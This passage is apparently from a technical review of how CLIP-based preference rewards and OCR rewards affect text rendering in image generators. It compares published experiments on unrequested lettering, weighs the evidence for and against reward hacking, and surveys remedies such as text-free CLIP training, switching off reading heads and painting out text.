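The two Stable Diffusion students, DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD, displayed prompt words about equally often when the prompt specified text. When Wang and colleagues expected no text, DiffusionOPD displayed prompt words more than three times as often as Flow-OPD. A generator can therefore get better at displaying requested words without adding unrequested ones as often as DiffusionOPD does.

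### Slogans and descriptions

The prompts that lead to lettering often read like titles or sayings. Wang and colleagues show fourteen prompts for which DiffusionOPD put prompt words in the picture. One is "the dawn of a new day", and another is advice about saving time that describes no scene. But some are ordinary descriptions, such as "The devil using a heat press".

The test for this pattern used 100 prompts in the style of slogans or titles and 100 descriptions of scenes with nothing to write on. Several four-step models each generated four pictures per prompt. Most of these models were made with TDM, a method for compressing a slower generator into one that needs only a few steps.

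| Four-step generator | Prompt words, slogans | Prompt words, descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original SD3.5 Medium, compressed | 16.8% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, compressed | 61.0% | 0% |
| Flow-OPD, compressed | 67.5% | 0% |
| DiffusionOPD, compressed | 78.2% | 0% |
| StepX-OPD | 82.0% | 0% |

Each model made 400 pictures from the descriptions, and none displayed a prompt word. At the 4.4% rate from the main test, we would expect about 18 such pictures per model. The compressed models may write less than the slower ones, but they wrote often enough when the prompt was a slogan. These generators therefore seem unlikely to put the word "turtle" in the sky when given a prompt such as "a turtle on a beach".

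This fits the way reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviour. The original model already wrote out one slogan in six in its pictures, so training could strengthen that behaviour. It never wrote out the descriptions, so training had no such behaviour to strengthen there.

"No text expected" is a loose category. Wang and colleagues selected 789 prompts more strictly, excluding those that name an existing entity or describe an object that could carry text. StepX-OPD displayed prompt words in 20 of its 2,367 pictures for these prompts, or 0.8%. The other 74 of its 94 cases came from the excluded prompts, where the rate was 2.9%. Some users who type a slogan or a film's name may well want to see it written, and Wang and colleagues didn't ask people which pictures they preferred.

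### PickScore or the OCR reward?

If displaying prompt words raises PickScore, training on PickScore should teach generators to display them. Among the Stable Diffusion models, those with higher PickScores displayed prompt words more often. But the models with the higher scores, the Flow-OPD and DiffusionOPD students, also learned from an OCR expert, whose training rewards copying words from the prompt into the picture. A student could learn this from prompts that ask for text and then also do it for prompts that don't.

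Wang and colleagues also plotted how often each prompt's three pictures displayed words from the prompt against their average PickScore. This plot can't show whether PickScore favours pictures with prompt words, because scores differ between prompts for many other reasons. Checking whether pictures with prompt words score higher than others made from the same prompt would be more informative.

A rough calculation suggests that lettering was not the main source of the higher scores. On prompts where Wang and colleagues expected no text, DiffusionOPD raised Stable Diffusion's average PickScore by 1.9 points, while the share of pictures with prompt words rose by 4 percentage points. Removing shared words from web pictures lowered their CLIP cosine by about 0.035, which corresponds to 3.5 points on PickScore's scale. If each additional picture with prompt words gained that much, the average would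 rise by 0.14 points, or 7% of the actual increase. The reward could still have encouraged lettering on the few prompts where the generator's pictures often included attempts at it.

Other kinds of training may also increase lettering, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with either reward. The version fine-tuned for GenEval displayed prompt words in 40 pictures instead of 21, although its PickScore was unchanged. But this difference is small, and three pictures for the same prompt aren't independent.

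The scores of the individual experts suggest that PickScore could contribute. The PickScore expert for Stable Diffusion wrote requested text more accurately than the original model (0.629 against 0.529), although it was trained without an OCR reward. The FLUX.1-dev expert improved by a similar amount. However, the GenEval experts also improved, though by less, and a model that writes requested text more accurately doesn't necessarily add text nobody requested.

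During training, each batch uses the expert that matches the source of the prompts, so StepX-OPD, the student, imitates the PickScore expert on prompts from the PickScore data. If this expert never displayed prompt words, imitating it should have made the student less likely to do so on similar prompts, yet StepX-OPD still displayed them in 94 pictures. But the words could also come from the OCR expert, because the student's initial weights included that expert's changes and what the student learns on OCR prompts can affect its behaviour on all prompts.

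The choice of experts affects how often a student displays prompt words. Wang and colleagues trained two students whose initial weights came from the same recipe. The one that learned from DiffusionOPD's experts displayed prompt words in 101 pictures, compared with 71 for the one that learned from Flow-OPD's. Both sets include PickScore and OCR experts, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two rewards.

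Experts trained on a single reward allow a more direct comparison. If the PickScore expert's pictures display many unrequested prompt words, an OCR reward can't be the reason. Wang and colleagues included four such experts in a count on the stricter set of prompts and show their pictures for the fourteen examples. In their discussion, they link the increase to combining capabilities and don't name a particular reward as the cause. The example pictures don't reliably show how often each expert displays prompt words, because the researchers chose prompts on which DiffusionOPD had done so.

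A cleaner experiment would train copies of one generator on the same prompts with PickScore alone, the OCR reward alone, both, or neither. If PickScore alone made the generator write more prompt words that it wasn't asked to display, PickScore would be a cause of the extra text. If only the combination did, PickScore might be reinforcing an ability the generator had learned from the OCR reward. Another copy trained on HPSv3, which doesn't use CLIP, would help show whether the effect is specific to CLIP-based rewards.

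### Unwanted text under a reward without CLIP

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a mixture of rewards. They audited 205 failures of their best model from the first stage of training and found two recurring problems: garbled or unrequested text, and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a different style. In one example, the trained generator covered a napkin with garbled strings, although the prompt didn't mention text.

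The 205 cases include both problems and possibly others, so fewer than 205 have unwanted text. The 205 are probably the prompts on which the trained model did worse than the original FLUX.2-dev, since Ban and colleagues report 204 clear losses on their 1,000 test prompts.

The first stage had two versions, one with PickScore as its preference reward and the other with a new Arena reward. The Arena reward was based on the VLM Qwen3.6-27B and trained on about 5 million votes from people comparing pictures on the Arena website. Ban and colleagues don't state which version they audited, but the Arena version is more likely because it did better when judged by the VLM they used to choose their best models. It won 64.2% of comparisons with the original generator, against 58.1% for the PickScore version. However, the PickScore version had the higher win rate under a second VLM judge.

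If Ban and colleagues did audit the Arena version, a generator can develop this problem without a CLIP-based reward. They attribute the problem to the preference reward, and in the next stage they cancelled any positive preference reward for pictures with garbled text.

However, other parts of the training could have contributed. The first stage also included a reward based on a Qwen model's answers to questions about whether the picture contained what the prompt had requested. Lettering could mislead the Qwen model, as "sixx ttutttas" apparently misled LLaVA. Another reward penalised unrequested additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence, about a third of the training set.

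The result is also harder to interpret because Gemini expanded each user's test prompt before the pictures were generated. It followed official instructions for FLUX.2, which include specifying the wording on signs, labels and similar objects so that FLUX.2 doesn't write gibberish. Some text in the pictures that the user didn't request may therefore have come from the expanded prompt. The original generator received expanded prompts too, so the expansion alone doesn't explain why the trained one did worse. But the instructions suggest that FLUX.2 already tended to write gibberish, and training could have amplified this.

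A reward for displaying prompt words would explain why a generator writes "turtle", but not why it puts garbled text on a napkin. The garbled text may appear because people prefer richly detailed scenes, which contain more objects with writing on them. Ban and colleagues' audit therefore shows that unwanted text can arise in other ways, but it doesn't directly test whether CLIP-based rewards encourage generators to write prompt words.

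They also applied the first stage to Ideogram 4, a generator known for good lettering, and added an OCR reward because training had made it worse at rendering requested text. They saw no clear reward hacking and skipped the later stages. This is slight evidence against the idea that an OCR reward is enough to make a generator add unrequested text. But the reward applied only to prompts that requested text, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged lettering in other images. They also looked for visible failures instead of counting prompt words, so they could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points in how often those words appeared.

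### Training runs without reported lettering

Hong and colleagues provide the main evidence against a general effect. Besides the run on HPS, they trained Janus-Pro on an object detector, on a VLM that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, and on HPS and the detector together. All four runs produced distorted, duplicated or merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head, but displayed text was not among the failures listed for any of them. In the HPS run, the measured scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The larger 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro showed similar trends. In the work on Pref-GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, training on HPSv2 failed by producing oversaturated colours, as the HPS run did.

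If lettering were the easiest way to raise a CLIP-based preference score, we would expect it to appear in these runs. Brighter colours are probably easier to learn, because almost any picture can become more saturated and every group of samples varies somewhat in colour, whereas a generator has to produce a recognisable word before the reward can reinforce it. Researchers stop the training once the colours or objects have degraded badly enough, possibly before lettering has had time to spread.

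Hong and colleagues inspected pictures but didn't run an OCR program to count prompt words, so their results don't rule out an occasional effect. Some of their example prompts, such as "a photo of a cow", also resemble the descriptions for which Wang and colleagues' models never displayed prompt words. Slogans would be a harder test of HPS if Janus-Pro sometimes writes them before training.

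## Do these rewards prefer legible text to garbled text?

CLIP-based rewards probably favour correct spelling to some extent, but they measure it poorly because they score a shrunken copy of the picture, in which small letters lose much of their shape. Developers who want accurate lettering usually add a separate reward based on text-recognition software, but this software often reads a malformed word as the correct one.

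### How much of a letter reaches the encoder

Before PickScore or HPSv2 scores a picture, the program shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. The ViT-H/14 encoder then cuts the result into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Take a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with letters 40 pixels high, which a person can read easily. After shrinking, their height is

$$40\times\frac{224}{1024}=8.75\text{ pixels}$$

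A single patch covers 64 by 64 pixels of the original picture, so it can contain a whole letter and parts of its neighbours. Shrinking the picture reduces a 5-pixel-thick stroke to about 1 pixel, and a 3-pixel break in that stroke becomes little more than a paler spot. The encoder therefore receives nearly the same input for a well-formed "e" and for one with a broken crossbar. A wrong letter should remain visible in a title 200 pixels high, because the title is still 44 pixels high after shrinking, or about three patches.

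The encoder also summarises all 256 patches in one vector, which must represent the scene as well as every displayed word. The ViT-H encoder that Hufe and colleagues tested identified only 63.5% of words, even when each was cropped to fill the picture. Each letter has less room in a poster with a dozen words and a background.

CLIP's text encoder has a different limit, which is that it doesn't receive letters. A tokenizer splits the prompt into pieces from a fixed list of about 49,000 common character sequences, and the encoder receives an ID number for each piece. A familiar word such as "turtle" is probably a single piece, so its ID doesn't encode its spelling. The tokenizer splits "tutrle" into several shorter pieces, which gives the encoder a quite different input. CLIP therefore has to learn from captioned images which letter shapes go with each piece, and the IDs don't show that "tutrle"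 is spelled almost like "turtle".

The tokenizer never processes the lettering in the picture, however. If a generator writes "tutrle", the image encoder encodes those shapes as a vector, and the score depends on how far that vector is from the prompt's. The loss from misspelling is probably gradual, as it was for Goh and colleagues' "-ing" neuron, so a slightly misspelt prompt word may still earn much of the reward for a correct one.

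### CLIPScore and human judgements of lettering

Sampaio, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TypeScore*, compared CLIPScore with people's judgements of how well pictures reproduced requested text. They wrote 118 prompts, each describing a picture and quoting the text it should display. The descriptions averaged about 34 words, including about 12 words of quoted text. DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Ideogram made pictures for these prompts. For each pair of pictures, three to five people chose the one whose lettering better matched the quotation.

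CLIPScore agreed with these choices significantly less than TypeScore, a metric that compares GPT-4o's transcript of the picture with the quotation. TypeScore also separated the generators by the accuracy of their lettering, but CLIPScore could not. Sampaio and colleagues argue that CLIP's image vectors lose the fine detail needed for this.

That is plausible, but their comparison allows another explanation. CLIPScore compares the picture with the whole prompt, and the quotation is only about a third of the prompt, so a picture with a misspelt slogan may score well by matching the rest, such as the style. Pictures from different generators also differ in much more than spelling. CLIPScore is evidently a poor guide to lettering in ordinary use, but these results don't show how far a given picture's score falls when one letter changes.

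The misspelt copy in the turtle test proposed earlier would measure that directly. Adding a copy with the correct letters but broken strokes would separate the effect of spelling from that of letter shape. Both copies should come in several text sizes, since the encoder may detect an error in a headline but not in small print.

### Better text without higher scores

If a reward strongly favours accurate text, a generator that learns to render text accurately should score higher on it. Wang and colleagues scored several versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, including experts trained on one reward each, and their figures allow a rough check of this.

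| Generator and training reward | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, original | 0.529 | 1.000 | 0.289 | 1.081 | 21.79 |
| SD3.5 Medium, OCR | 0.924 | 0.994 | 0.274 | 1.015 | 21.66 |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.629 | 1.004 | 0.325 | 1.396 | 23.30 |
| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.597 | 1.020 | 0.277 | 1.222 | 21.66 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 0.588 | 0.969 | 0.299 | 1.086 | 21.96 |
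| FLUX.1-dev, OCR | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.298 | 1.138 | 21.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.678 | 1.000 | 0.325 | 1.412 | 23.57 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.663 | 0.997 | 0.303 | 1.292 | 22.06 |

The columns are based on different prompts. Text accuracy measures how closely an OCR program's transcript matches the requested words, averaged over 4,072 pictures for prompts that ask for text. PickScore is averaged over 8,192 pictures for its own benchmark prompts, fewer than 5% of which specify any text. The other three scores come from 750 pictures, 250 each for the text prompts, the PickScore prompts and GenEval's prompts about objects. A CLIPScore of 1.000 here corresponds to a cosine of 0.30.

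We can therefore learn almost nothing from the PickScore column about how PickScore rates requested text. When Wang and colleagues compressed the original Stable Diffusion to generate images in four steps, its text accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.335, but its PickScore rose slightly, from 21.79 to 21.87.

A third of the pictures behind the CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward averages came from prompts that asked for text in the picture. For Stable Diffusion, OCR training raised text accuracy by 0.395, but all three averages fell. The training also seems to have damaged the pictures in other ways, since the average rating from DeQA, a model that rates image quality, fell from 4.045 to 3.849. That damage could have outweighed any gain from better spelling, so the lower averages don't show that the rewards penalise legible text.

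FLUX.1-dev gives a somewhat cleaner comparison because its DeQA rating fell only from 4.298 to 4.254. Text accuracy rose by 0.354, CLIPScore and ImageReward also rose, and HPSv2.1 barely changed. The rise in CLIPScore was 0.004 in cosine similarity. If it came entirely from the text prompts, their pictures gained about 0.012 each, a third of what shared words contributed to the web pictures in Lin and colleagues' inpainting test. But GenEval training raised CLIPScore by twice as much while improving text accuracy by only 0.075, so improvements elsewhere in the picture can easily affect CLIPScore more than the lettering does. Scores for the 250 text pictures alone would be much more informative.

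The PickScore experts may have gained text accuracy mostly because they learned to follow prompts more closely in general. Training on GenEval, whose object detector ignores spelling, raised text accuracy nearly as much. If GenEval's gains are a fair measure of that general benefit, only 0.032 and 0.015 are left to attribute to PickScore itself, and each figure comes from a single trained expert.

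In *TextAlign*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev to write more accurately by showing it preferred and rejected pictures. On a benchmark designed for lettering, its text accuracy improved but its PickScore fell. Most other preference scores for their trained generators stayed close to those of the originals. The fall in PickScore may reflect a change in style, but any gain from better text was too small to prevent it.

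### Why developers add a separate text reward

Preference training can also worsen spelling in an image model that already renders text well, which is why Ban and colleagues added an OCR reward for Ideogram 4. They don't attribute the decline to either of their preference rewards, PickScore and the Qwen-based Arena reward, so the decline is not clear evidence against CLIP in particular.

Their reward based on a Qwen model's answers to questions about each picture could already catch wrong words, but the average prompt had 18 questions. If one of them concerned the wording on a sign, getting it wrong would lower that reward by only about an eighteenth, which a more attractive picture could easily offset.

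The OCR reward gives the wording much more weight. A VLM transcribes all the visible text without seeing the prompt. For each text that the prompt asked for, the reward is

$$r=0.5\,e+0.3\,p+0.2\,c$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the exact text appears in the transcript and 0 otherwise, $p$ measures how similar the strings are, and $c$ is the share of the requested words that appear anywhere in the transcript. Suppose the requested text is "TURTLE BEACH" and the picture displays "TURTLE BAECH". Then $e$ is 0 and $c$ is 0.5. If $p$ is the share of the 12 characters that need no correction, it is 0.83, and the total is 0.35. The correct text would get 1.

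The large bonus for an exact match discourages near misses. The two smaller terms help when every picture in a group has a mistake, because they still separate a picture with one wrong letter from one with a row of random letters. Ban and colleagues average the result over all the texts that a prompt requests.

*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a more complete separation. Its developers trained one expert model for text in two languages and others for aesthetics, infographics and image editing, each with its own data and rewards. They then trained a single model to imitate all the experts. They argue that optimising everything at once lets competing goals interfere and weakens the gains on each task. Their argument fits a reward that responds much more to colour and composition than to one wrong letter, though it isn't specifically about CLIP.

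### When a recogniser corrects the mistake

The simplest OCR reward counts the edits needed to turn the transcript $\hat t$ into the requested text $t$:

$$R_{\text{OCR}}=1-\frac{d(\hat t,t)}{\max(|\hat t|,|t|)}$$

The distance $d$ is the smallest number of letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, and the vertical bars denote a string's length. Turning "tutrle" into "turtle" takes two replacements, so a picture that shows "tutrle" scores $1-2/6$, or 0.67, if the recogniser transcribes it exactly. If the recogniser reads it as "turtle", the picture scores 1.

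Sampaio and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by comparing several programs' transcripts of 590 generated pictures with transcripts made by people. The table gives the edit distance between the two transcripts divided by their average length, so lower values are better.

| Program | Distance from the human transcript |
|---|---|
| OCR | 0.650 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.618 |
| OCR, then GPT-4o | 0.355 |
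| GPT-4V | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 0.315 |

The OCR program often missed the main text or added stray characters, which lowers the reward for good lettering. The VLMs tended to fix typos and word order despite instructions not to, so a transcript can match the prompt better than the lettering does. The VLMs' errors are more dangerous in training because they raise the reward where the generator has made a mistake.

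These programs are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are presumably more accurate, but two studies from 2026 report the same weakness. *GlyphPrinter* (Shuai, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of pictures, one with correct characters and one with incorrect characters, that recognisers read identically. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to what recognisers have learned about language. A recogniser that has seen "turtle" thousands of times can fill in a missing stroke because no other word fits.

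The ability to read malformed words is useful for scanning old documents, but in a reward it hides the defect. If a well-formed word and a malformed one both earn 1, the reward does not favour the well-formed one. If the picture with the malformed word also has fewer spelling errors elsewhere, training will reinforce that picture, including the malformed word.

This also makes the figure of 0.924 for the OCR-trained Stable Diffusion harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues measured it with PaddleOCR, the same tool that supplied the training reward. An independent recogniser would be a better check, and human readers would be better still.

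### Judging the shapes of letters

In *TIQA*, Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) cut out pieces of text from generated pictures and had at least 50 people rate the lettering in each piece from 0 to 5. They asked raters to judge broken strokes, malformed letters and uneven spacing, and to ignore meaning and spelling as far as possible, so a neatly drawn misspelling such as "tutrle" should get a higher rating than a ragged "turtle".

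The researchers used 10,000 of these rated crops to train and test ANTIQA, a small network that predicts the ratings. On held-out crops, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the human ratings, compared with 0.788 for PaddleOCR's confidence score. Unlike the OCR reward described above, that score measures the certainty of the reading, whether or not the requested words were found. Still, the gap suggests that text can be easy to recognise but look bad.

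Another model in the comparison, a vision transformer that started from ImageNet training instead of CLIP, reached 0.927 after Koltsov and colleagues trained it on the same crops. They resized each crop to 224 by 448 pixels, so the letters filled much of the input. A vision transformer can evidently learn to judge letter shapes from close-up crops and suitable ratings. CLIP's difficulty probably comes from shrinking the whole picture and from training on captions, which seldom mention a broken stroke.

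VLMs have a similar difficulty with whole pictures. In a second test, ten newer generators each made five pictures for each of 30 prompts with a lot of text. The researchers then measured how well each method ranked the five pictures that shared a prompt and a generator. Qwen3-VL's average rank correlation with the ratings of text quality was 0.05 when it scored the whole picture and 0.25 when it scored the pieces of text separately. A small defect takes up few pixels in a full picture, and the rest of the scene can dominate the judgement.

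The table gives the average human rating of the pictures each method would keep if it were used as a filter on the same pictures, keeping the best of five. When rating text quality, the raters saw only the text on a white background.

| How the picture was chosen | Text quality | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.57 | 3.01 |
| Qwen3-VL, whole picture | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-VL, pieces of text | 2.81 | 3.13 |
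| PaddleOCR confidence | 2.91 | 3.15 |
| ANTIQA | 2.93 | 3.31 |
| Highest human rating | 3.07 | 3.47 |

PaddleOCR's confidence is almost as good as ANTIQA for choosing clean text, but much less useful for choosing pictures that people like overall. The main comparison doesn't include PickScore, HPSv2 or the other CLIP-based rewards. They would be easy to add, because each one scores a picture against a prompt.

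People care about the lettering in such pictures. The rank correlation between text quality and overall quality was 0.78 across all 1,500 pictures, and it still averaged 0.51 within sets of five that shared a prompt and generator. Someone choosing between two posters will therefore tend to pick the one with cleaner text. A reward model trained on enough such choices should learn to favour clean text too, if its encoder can detect the difference. But these prompts call for dense layouts and long paragraphs, whereas few of PickScore's benchmark prompts specify any text.

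### Rewards that look for defects

Several new methods are designed to catch errors that edit distance misses. Cui and colleagues replace edit distance with eight yes-or-no checks by a VLM. Two are for a lack of readable text and badly misshapen letters, three are for missing, extra or replaced words, and three are for missing, extra or replaced letters. The reward is the share of checks the picture passes, so a poster whose only mistake is one extra letter gets 7/8.

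This reward depends on the kinds of error in a picture, not the number of errors. One misspelt word and ten words misspelt in the same way get the same score. A picture with no text would fail two or three checks and get at least 0.625. A picture that attempts the text but has a missing word, an extra word, a wrong letter and a misshapen letter would fail four and get 0.5. Training could therefore favour leaving the text out when the attempts in a group are bad.

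In practice, this doesn't seem to have prevented learning. Cui and colleagues tested the trained generators with a separate OCR model, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, and found that text accuracy improved. Their GRPO-trained Z-Image-Turbo had the highest text accuracy of the generators they compared. People also preferred the GRPO-trained versions to the originals for the accuracy of the text and how well it fitted into the picture. The check for misshapen letters may be the weakest of the eight, because Qwen3-VL judged text in whole pictures poorly in Koltsov and colleagues' test. The VLM also has the requested text when it looks for wrong words, which may bias it towards finding the requested ones.

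For this part of training, Shuai and colleagues generated 7,117 pictures with almost 900 different sets of requested text, and people rather than a recogniser marked which regions of text were correct. The usual approach would be to compare whole pictures. If the requested text were "12345" and one picture got "123" right while another got "45" right, that approach would favour the first because it is more accurate overall, and the generator would learn little about how to write "45".

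Their method compares regions instead. It favours a correct region over the incorrect version of the same region in another picture, and over incorrect regions in the same picture. In their experiments, the resulting generator formed characters more accurately than existing methods. However, people have to mark the errors by hand, and the generator needs an image of the requested characters and their positions as input. The method also can't simply be added to PickScore as another score.

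Hu and colleagues keep an automatic reward but train it to report defects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to locate each piece of text and transcribe it with a special mark for every malformed character. The model doesn't see the requested text, so it can't use the prompt to guess what a damaged word should be. For each requested text, the reward combines a spelling score $s$ with a letter-shape score $d$:

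$$r=(1-w)\,s+w\,d,\qquad d=1-\kappa\,\frac{a}{L}$$

In the second formula, $a$ is a weighted count of the defects, $L$ is the length of the transcript, and $\kappa$ sets how harsh the penalty is. The program keeps $d$ between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ determines how much letter shapes matter compared with spelling.

The new method also compares each requested text separately across the pictures for a prompt. Suppose picture A has a poor title (0.4) and a perfect subtitle (1.0), while picture B has a good title (0.9) and a poor subtitle (0.3). The averages are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so ordinary training would reinforce everything in A, including its poor title. The new method reinforces B's title and A's subtitle. The text has no settled position in the early, noisy steps of generation, so training begins with a score for the whole picture and shifts towards the separate scores as the noise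 decreases.

This reward's separate scores penalise unrequested text only for malformed characters, so neatly written extra words do as well as no extra words. The score for the whole picture compares the full transcript with the requested text, so even well-formed extra words can lower the reward.

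## What reduces the reward for unwanted text, and at what cost?

Several methods make CLIP respond less to displayed text, but apparently nobody has tested any of them inside a preference reward model such as PickScore. Weakening CLIP's ability to read makes it harder to reward the lettering that some prompts ask for. Developers have tried two other remedies while training generators. One cancels the reward for garbled text, and the other reduced the number of pictures that displayed words from the prompt without being asked to by only about a tenth.

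### Training CLIP on pictures without text

The most thorough remedy is to train a new encoder on data chosen so that it doesn't learn to read. Lin and colleagues started with LAION-2B, dropped every picture in which DeepSolo had found text, and then removed duplicates and pairs with low CLIP or aesthetic scores. They trained a CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs.

| | Text-free model | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | DataComp "large", unfiltered |
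|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 107 million | 400 million | 2 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Cosine of a rendered word with the typed word | 0.163 | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.338 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 52.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% | 45.9% |
| Average over 38 tests | 0.443 | 0.525 | 0.565 | 0.437 |

The cosine for rendered words fell to 0.163, about half of OpenAI's. The model may still recognise a little text, since DeepSolo misses some. Lin and colleagues don't report the model's cosine for unrelated words and pictures, which would show how much of the 0.163 comes from recognising text.

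The CLIP model trained on text-free pairs had ImageNet accuracy 10.7 points lower than OpenAI's CLIP, which had almost four times as many training pairs. The smaller dataset is probably the reason, because text-free pairs gave better ImageNet accuracy than random ones when Lin and colleagues kept the number of pairs equal. About 900 million LAION-2B pictures contain no detected text, so most of the later reduction came from other filters, which a developer could loosen. Most of the computation would go into training the encoder, because fine-tuning it on human choices took less than an hour for PickScore.

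Dropping every picture with text also discards useful ones, such as a street scene with a shop sign. T-MARS (Maini et al., 2023) instead masks the text in each picture, uses CLIP to score what remains against the caption, and drops the picture-caption pairs that score poorly. This removes a plain book cover captioned with its title but can keep the street scene. A model trained on the remaining pairs could still learn to read text in pictures if their captions repeat the words on signs as well as describing the scene.

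Lin and colleagues used BLIP to test what a model loses without displayed text. They trained their versions of BLIP further on each task, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on photographs whose captions mention the writing in them. The caption scores below measure agreement with human captions, and the last two columns show how often the model picked the right caption for a photograph.

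| Original training pairs | Caption score, ordinary | Caption score, with writing | Right caption, ordinary | Right caption, with writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 115.6 | 53.7 | 65.5% | 72.5% |
| No displayed text | 116.2 | 41.5 | 66.5% | 48.7% |
| Displayed text in every picture | 108.9 | 92.1 | 58.5% | 81.4% |

Training on text-free pairs instead of random pairs raised the caption score for ordinary photographs by only 0.6 points and lowered the score for photographs with writing by 12.2. Further training on each task didn't make up for the loss. An ImageReward model built on a BLIP trained on text-free pairs would therefore probably be worse at checking whether a sign has the right words.

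### Weakening reading in an existing encoder

Modifying an already trained encoder takes much less computation than training a new one. Researchers have tried this in two settings where a program adjusts a picture to match a text. When Materzyńska and colleagues removed spelling information from the CLIP score, lettering appeared in far fewer of the resulting pictures, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly. SpectralCLIP, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues for repainting a picture in a style given by a text, masks the band of frequencies that written words occupy in CLIP's embedding. Both methods modify plain CLIP, so they don't show how the same changes would affect a preference reward model.

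Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix (2023) instead adds a token to the text and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The token is trained so that a photograph with a misleading word on it still matches the name of the object it shows.

Liu and colleagues compared this with switching off the attention heads that carry information about written words. In each of these heads, they made the class token attend only to itself, so the head passed on nothing from the image patches. They chose the heads using their measure of either picture similarity or response to lettering. The table gives the share of objects identified correctly, averaged over five OpenCLIP models, including ViT-H/14.

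| Method | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with notes (RTA-100) | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | Pictures with edited-in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues' heads off | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by picture similarity off | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by lettering off | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |

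The loss on ordinary photographs is small, but those photographs come from 100 ImageNet categories, and prompts for image generators cover far more. In Hufe and colleagues' test with ViT-L, Defense-Prefix raised accuracy on such categories by 1.9 points, probably because they had trained it on them. On aircraft models, Defense-Prefix lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and switching off heads lowered accuracy by 1.7. The column also does not include the loss of reading ability, which was larger in Hufe and colleagues' test on cropped words.

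Liu and colleagues reduced the loss on ordinary photographs with a version that acts only when a head is unusually active. For a picture $x$, they measure the size $\varphi(x)$ of the head's contribution to the class token. They compare it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for text-free pictures, and switch the head off if

$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

For the largest model, this reduced the loss from 2.9 points to 0.4. But a head's activity depends on whether the picture contains text, so a sign that the prompt requested can activate it as easily as a stray word. A reward model would need to adjust to the prompt, and could do so by using the full encoder for prompts that request lettering and the weakened one for the rest. The two sets of scores wouldn't need to be comparable, because methods such as GRPO compare pictures made from the same prompt.

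Fine-tuning can leave the reading heads in place, at least when the purpose is something other than reward modelling. Hufe and colleagues tested WhyLesionCLIP, a skin-lesion classifier based on OpenCLIP's ViT-L. Misleading labels written on the pictures lowered its accuracy by up to 22.1 points, and switching off its reading heads recovered up to 19.3 points. PickScore and HPSv2 may well have kept such heads too.

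The method suits these two models best because they score the picture with a single vector taken from the class token. Hufe and colleagues stop the heads from writing to the class token but leave the patch vectors alone. MPS and ImageReward compare the prompt with features of individual patches, so information about the lettering could still reach the score.

Training a generator would also test the defence harder than a fixed set of photographs does. Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks optimised against their defence, because adding text isn't differentiable, but reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient through the scorer. A generator trained on the weakened score would learn to produce any lettering that still raised it, and ViT-H can still recognise many words without its reading heads.

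### Hiding the text before scoring

A program could instead paint over all displayed text before the reward model scores the picture, so the word "turtle" in the sky would add nothing to the score. Belouadi and colleagues did something similar when they scrambled the letters in scientific figures, which changed the ranking of some systems.

Lin and colleagues' control pictures give an idea of the side effects of painting out text. Painting over random areas shaped like all of a picture's text lowered the average cosine by only 0.010, far less than removing the words shared with the caption did. An otherwise identical picture that never had text would therefore probably score slightly higher than one whose text the program had painted out. A developer wants this ranking if nobody asked for the text.

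The program has to find the text first. If it misses a distorted "turtle" that CLIP still matches with the prompt, the picture keeps its advantage, so training may favour distorted lettering.

Hiding text fails when the prompt asks for text. One of Ban and colleagues' test prompts asks for a round logo for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV. With the lettering painted out, the reward model can't distinguish a logo with the right name from one with a misspelt name, and it may score a logo with no name just as highly. Lin and colleagues also cite slogans and brand logos as cases where text is part of the picture's intended meaning.

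A developer could hide text only for prompts that don't call for any, and use an OCR reward for the others. But this requires sorting the prompts, and some don't ask for text explicitly. The logo prompt gives the channel's name without quotation marks and never says to write it. In the PickScore benchmark, 222 of the 2,048 prompts either specify text or name an object that bears it. A classifier with a 10% error rate would missort about 205 prompts, nearly as many as call for text. Ban and colleagues' classifier had roughly that error rate on the related question of whether a prompt calls for strict adherence, agreeing with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts.

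Another idea is to hide only text unrelated to the prompt. *QuISE* (2026) protects VLMs from misleading writing by editing content that is irrelevant to the question. This makes sense when the writing contradicts the picture, as with "iPod" on an apple. It might not solve the problem for a reward model, because the unwanted word "turtle" is highly relevant to the prompt "a turtle".

### Cancelling the reward for garbled text

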